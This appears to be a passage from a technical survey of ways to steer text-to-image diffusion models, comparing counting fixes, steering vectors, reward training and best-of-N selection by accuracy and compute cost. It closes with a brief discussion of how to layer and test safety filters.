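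Training on more pictures didn't fix counting. Zhao and colleagues trained three models on between 1,000 and 500,000 drawings with known counts, and exact accuracy stayed below 23%. FLUX.1-dev's average error fell from 13.8 objects to 4.3 after training on 1,000 drawings, but was 4.5 after training on 500,000. They conclude that larger models and datasets alone don't fix counting. However, they trained only rank-16 LoRAs, so the experiment doesn't show what a larger model could learn in full pretraining.

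Their own method changes both the seed and the weights. It chooses one box for each requested object and changes the noise inside the boxes. One version multiplies that noise by 0.1, and another adds a smooth bump at the centre of each box. The researchers train the model with the same kind of noise so it learns to draw one object in each box.

| Intervention | Model and task | Correct counts |
|---|---|---|
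| Listing every object in the prompt | FLUX.1-dev trained on drawings, 1–50 objects | 20.0% → 25.8% |
| Adding count-aware noise to that training | FLUX.1-dev trained on drawings, 1–50 objects | 20.0% → 85.3% |
| Training on natural scenes | FLUX.1-dev, 2–6 objects | 72.5% → 74.8% |
| Training on natural scenes with count-aware noise | FLUX.1-dev, 2–6 objects | 72.5% → 86.3% |
| Steering cross-attention activations | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | About 4% higher |
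| Training on the GenEval reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval counting prompts | 50% → 95% |

*CountSteer* (Boo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the network's internal signals differ consistently depending on whether the finished image has the right number of objects. Steering with those signals helped only slightly, so even a reliable internal sign of an error may be a weak way to correct it.

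The reward-training result comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained on prompts for two to four objects. Zhao and colleagues tested the same trained model on larger numbers and had people count the objects. The model produced the right number for 95% of prompts asking for four objects, 44% for five, 30% for six and 2.5% (one image out of 40) for seven.

For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the best remedy therefore depends on the number:

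- For two to four objects, the original model is right about half the time, so selection is a sensible first choice.
- For five or six, it is right 13% of the time, and reward training raises this to 48%. Best-of-4 with the trained model would then succeed 93% of the time if every prompt had that success rate and the scorer never miscounted.
- For seven, even the trained model almost always fails. The layout probably has to come from count-aware noise, or from a map for a ControlNet. Zhao and colleagues tested their noise above six objects only on drawings, so its accuracy in natural scenes with seven objects is unknown.

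Selection also requires a scorer that can count accurately. The counting program that Zhao and colleagues used was right for 99.8% of their test drawings, but its accuracy dropped substantially on natural images, where objects overlap. People should check a sample of the scorer's decisions before an operator relies on it.

### When a one-off cost pays for itself

Selection adds a cost to every image delivered, while fitted vectors or new weights cost a lot once and then almost nothing per image. The two approaches cost the same after

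$$N=\frac{\text{one-off cost}}{\text{extra cost per delivered image}}$$

images. In Meral and colleagues' tests, fitting vectors took between 5.6 and 16.8 GPU-hours per image model. Taking 17 hours gives a one-off cost of 61,200 GPU-seconds. Best-of-4 generates three extra images for each one delivered, which adds 6 GPU-seconds if an image takes 2. The break-even volume is therefore 61,200 / 6 = 10,200 images.

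This calculation leaves out the compute used to train the model that the vectors imitate. Meral and colleagues used public models and don't report how many GPU-hours it took to train them. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that AWM, a newer training method, took 79 GPU-hours for text rendering and 205 for PickScore. The next table adds these to the 17 hours and also shows the compute needed to train the vectors directly by reward. The last two columns replace best-of-4 with other ways of selecting images. Stopping at the first accepted image took an average of 2.1 images per request in Xu and colleagues' tests, so it adds only 2.2 GPU-seconds.

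| One-off work | Best-of-4 | Stopping at the first accepted image | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting vectors, 17 hours | 10,200 | 27,800 | 2,000 |
| Fitting plus 79 hours of training | 57,600 | 157,000 | 11,500 |
| Fitting plus 205 hours of training | 133,000 | 363,000 | 26,600 |
| Training vectors directly, 123 hours | 73,800 | 201,000 | 14,800 |
| Training vectors directly, 183 hours | 110,000 | 299,000 | 22,000 |

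Including the training raises the break-even volume for best-of-4 from about 10,000 images to between 58,000 and 133,000. These figures are approximate because they weight all processor hours equally, even though a B200 is faster than an H100.

The training method can matter even more. The survey reports that AWM runs 8 to 24 times faster than Flow-GRPO, so training with Flow-GRPO could raise the break-even volume above a million images. *FlowAWR* (2026) reports that each update on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 0.13 GPU-hours for text, 0.23 for PickScore and 0.25 for GenEval. A run of 1,000 updates would take roughly 130 to 255 GPU-hours, similar to the figures in the table.

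Anyone who already has reward-trained weights can usually use them directly. A LoRA merged into the original weights adds no time to generation, so fitting vectors to it doesn't make generation faster. Fitting makes sense if the host wants a tiny file or needs to keep the original weights unchanged.

The calculation also assumes that the alternatives work equally well, but they often don't. If best-of-4 never produces a correct image for a prompt, its lower cost doesn't matter. A fairer comparison uses the cost per correct image, measured on users' real prompts.

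### The four levels against the five criteria

The GenEval figures in this table come from separate evaluations, so small differences between cells mean little.

| | Output | Trajectory | Representation | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Accepts or rejects whole images; a mask limits repairs to one region | The guidance weight is easy to adjust, but high weights distort colours and reduce variety | Strength can change with each request; on Stable Diffusion 1.5, more strength steadily added style | Can change a skill greatly: accuracy on positions rose from 24% to 99% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
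| Interpretability | A person can check each decision against the image | Scores show why a search kept a run, but early scores are unreliable | Sparse features can locate objects, but suppressing them left artefacts in 43–61% of images | Hard to trace: Stable Diffusion 1.4 could still reproduce memorised images after targeted pruning |
| Persistence | Often survives a change of model, but not release of the weights | Usually survives new prompts and seeds, but not release | Disappears on release unless someone merges it into the weights | Stays in the released file, though further training can undo it |
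| Cost | No preparation; best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds instead of 1.75 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Search with four particles took 17.4 seconds instead of 4.6 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 | From minutes to 17 GPU-hours to make vectors, then almost nothing per image | About 80 to 205 GPU-hours for reward training with AWM, then nothing per image after merging |
| Failure correction | Up to four attempts raised GenEval from 67.8% to 79.9% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Search raised GenEval from 51.0% to 62.9% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 1.2 points above best-of-4 | Fitted vectors solved 91% of the GenEval cases that reward training fixed on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Reward training raised GenEval from 63% to 95% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |

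### Combining levels

A signal inside the network may help detect an error but be a poor way to correct it, in which case the correction can be made at another level. *ATHENA* (2026) does this for counting. It estimates the number of objects from intermediate representations, then uses the estimate to correct the noise during the run. Boo and colleagues instead used the internal signal to steer the activations. Comparing the two methods on the same model would show whether it helps to detect an error at one level and correct it at another.

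Search can also add to the benefits of a tuned model. On Stable Diffusion XL, Singhal and colleagues measured GenEval for all four combinations of preference tuning and search, which makes it possible to calculate whether one changes the effect of the other:

$$\text{interaction}=\text{both}-\text{tuning alone}-\text{search alone}+\text{neither}.$$

The interaction is 67.6 − 58.1 − 64.9 + 55.7 = 0.3 points, so the two gains added up almost exactly. The ImageReward results are less favourable, with an interaction of −0.09, and search scored higher on the original model (1.30) than on the tuned one (1.20). The same four tests, run with identical prompts and seeds, can show whether the gains from any other pair of interventions add up.

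Reward training could make search less useful by reducing variety. Training on PickScore roughly halved the variety between seeds in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. If most images for a prompt look alike, they may also share the same mistake, and best-of-4 would then help little. Measuring the gain from best-of-4 before and after training would test this.

Two versions of a model may make different mistakes, however. Meral and colleagues looked at cases that the original model and the reward-trained model both failed with the same seed. Steering the original model with fitted vectors solved 33% of these cases on GenEval and 27% on text rendering. An operator could therefore try the steered model when the trained one fails, although a new seed on the trained model might work just as well.

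Guidance and activation steering interact because the guidance weight multiplies the effect of the steering vectors. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using only the prompted-pass vectors raised PickScore by 1.50 points, while using only the unprompted-pass vectors lowered it by 1.34. The vectors still worked at guidance weights from 3 to 7, but a host should retune the steering strength outside that range.

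There is less evidence on larger combinations. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure directly how well language model adaptations combine, and that combining several LoRAs cleanly remains difficult. A sensible precaution is to add one intervention at a time and keep it only if it improves the whole system's results.

For content that must never appear, the layers should catch different failures. Suppose an erased model still produces the content for 2% of requests and an output filter misses 5% of such images. If these failures are independent, 0.1% of requests produce an unwanted image that passes the filter. They usually aren't independent, because an unusual prompt that gets around the erasure may also produce an image that is hard for the filter to recognise.

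OpenAI's safety tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0 suggest such a dependence in a deployed system with several layers. With thinking mode off, the prompt filter caught 69% of the violations that the image filter missed. With thinking mode on, the model had already prevented many violations, and the prompt filter caught 46% of those the image filter missed.

An operator should test the complete system with adversarial prompts, then switch off one safeguard at a time to see how much each contributes. If the weights will be public, the erased model also has to pass the persistence checks without any filters.
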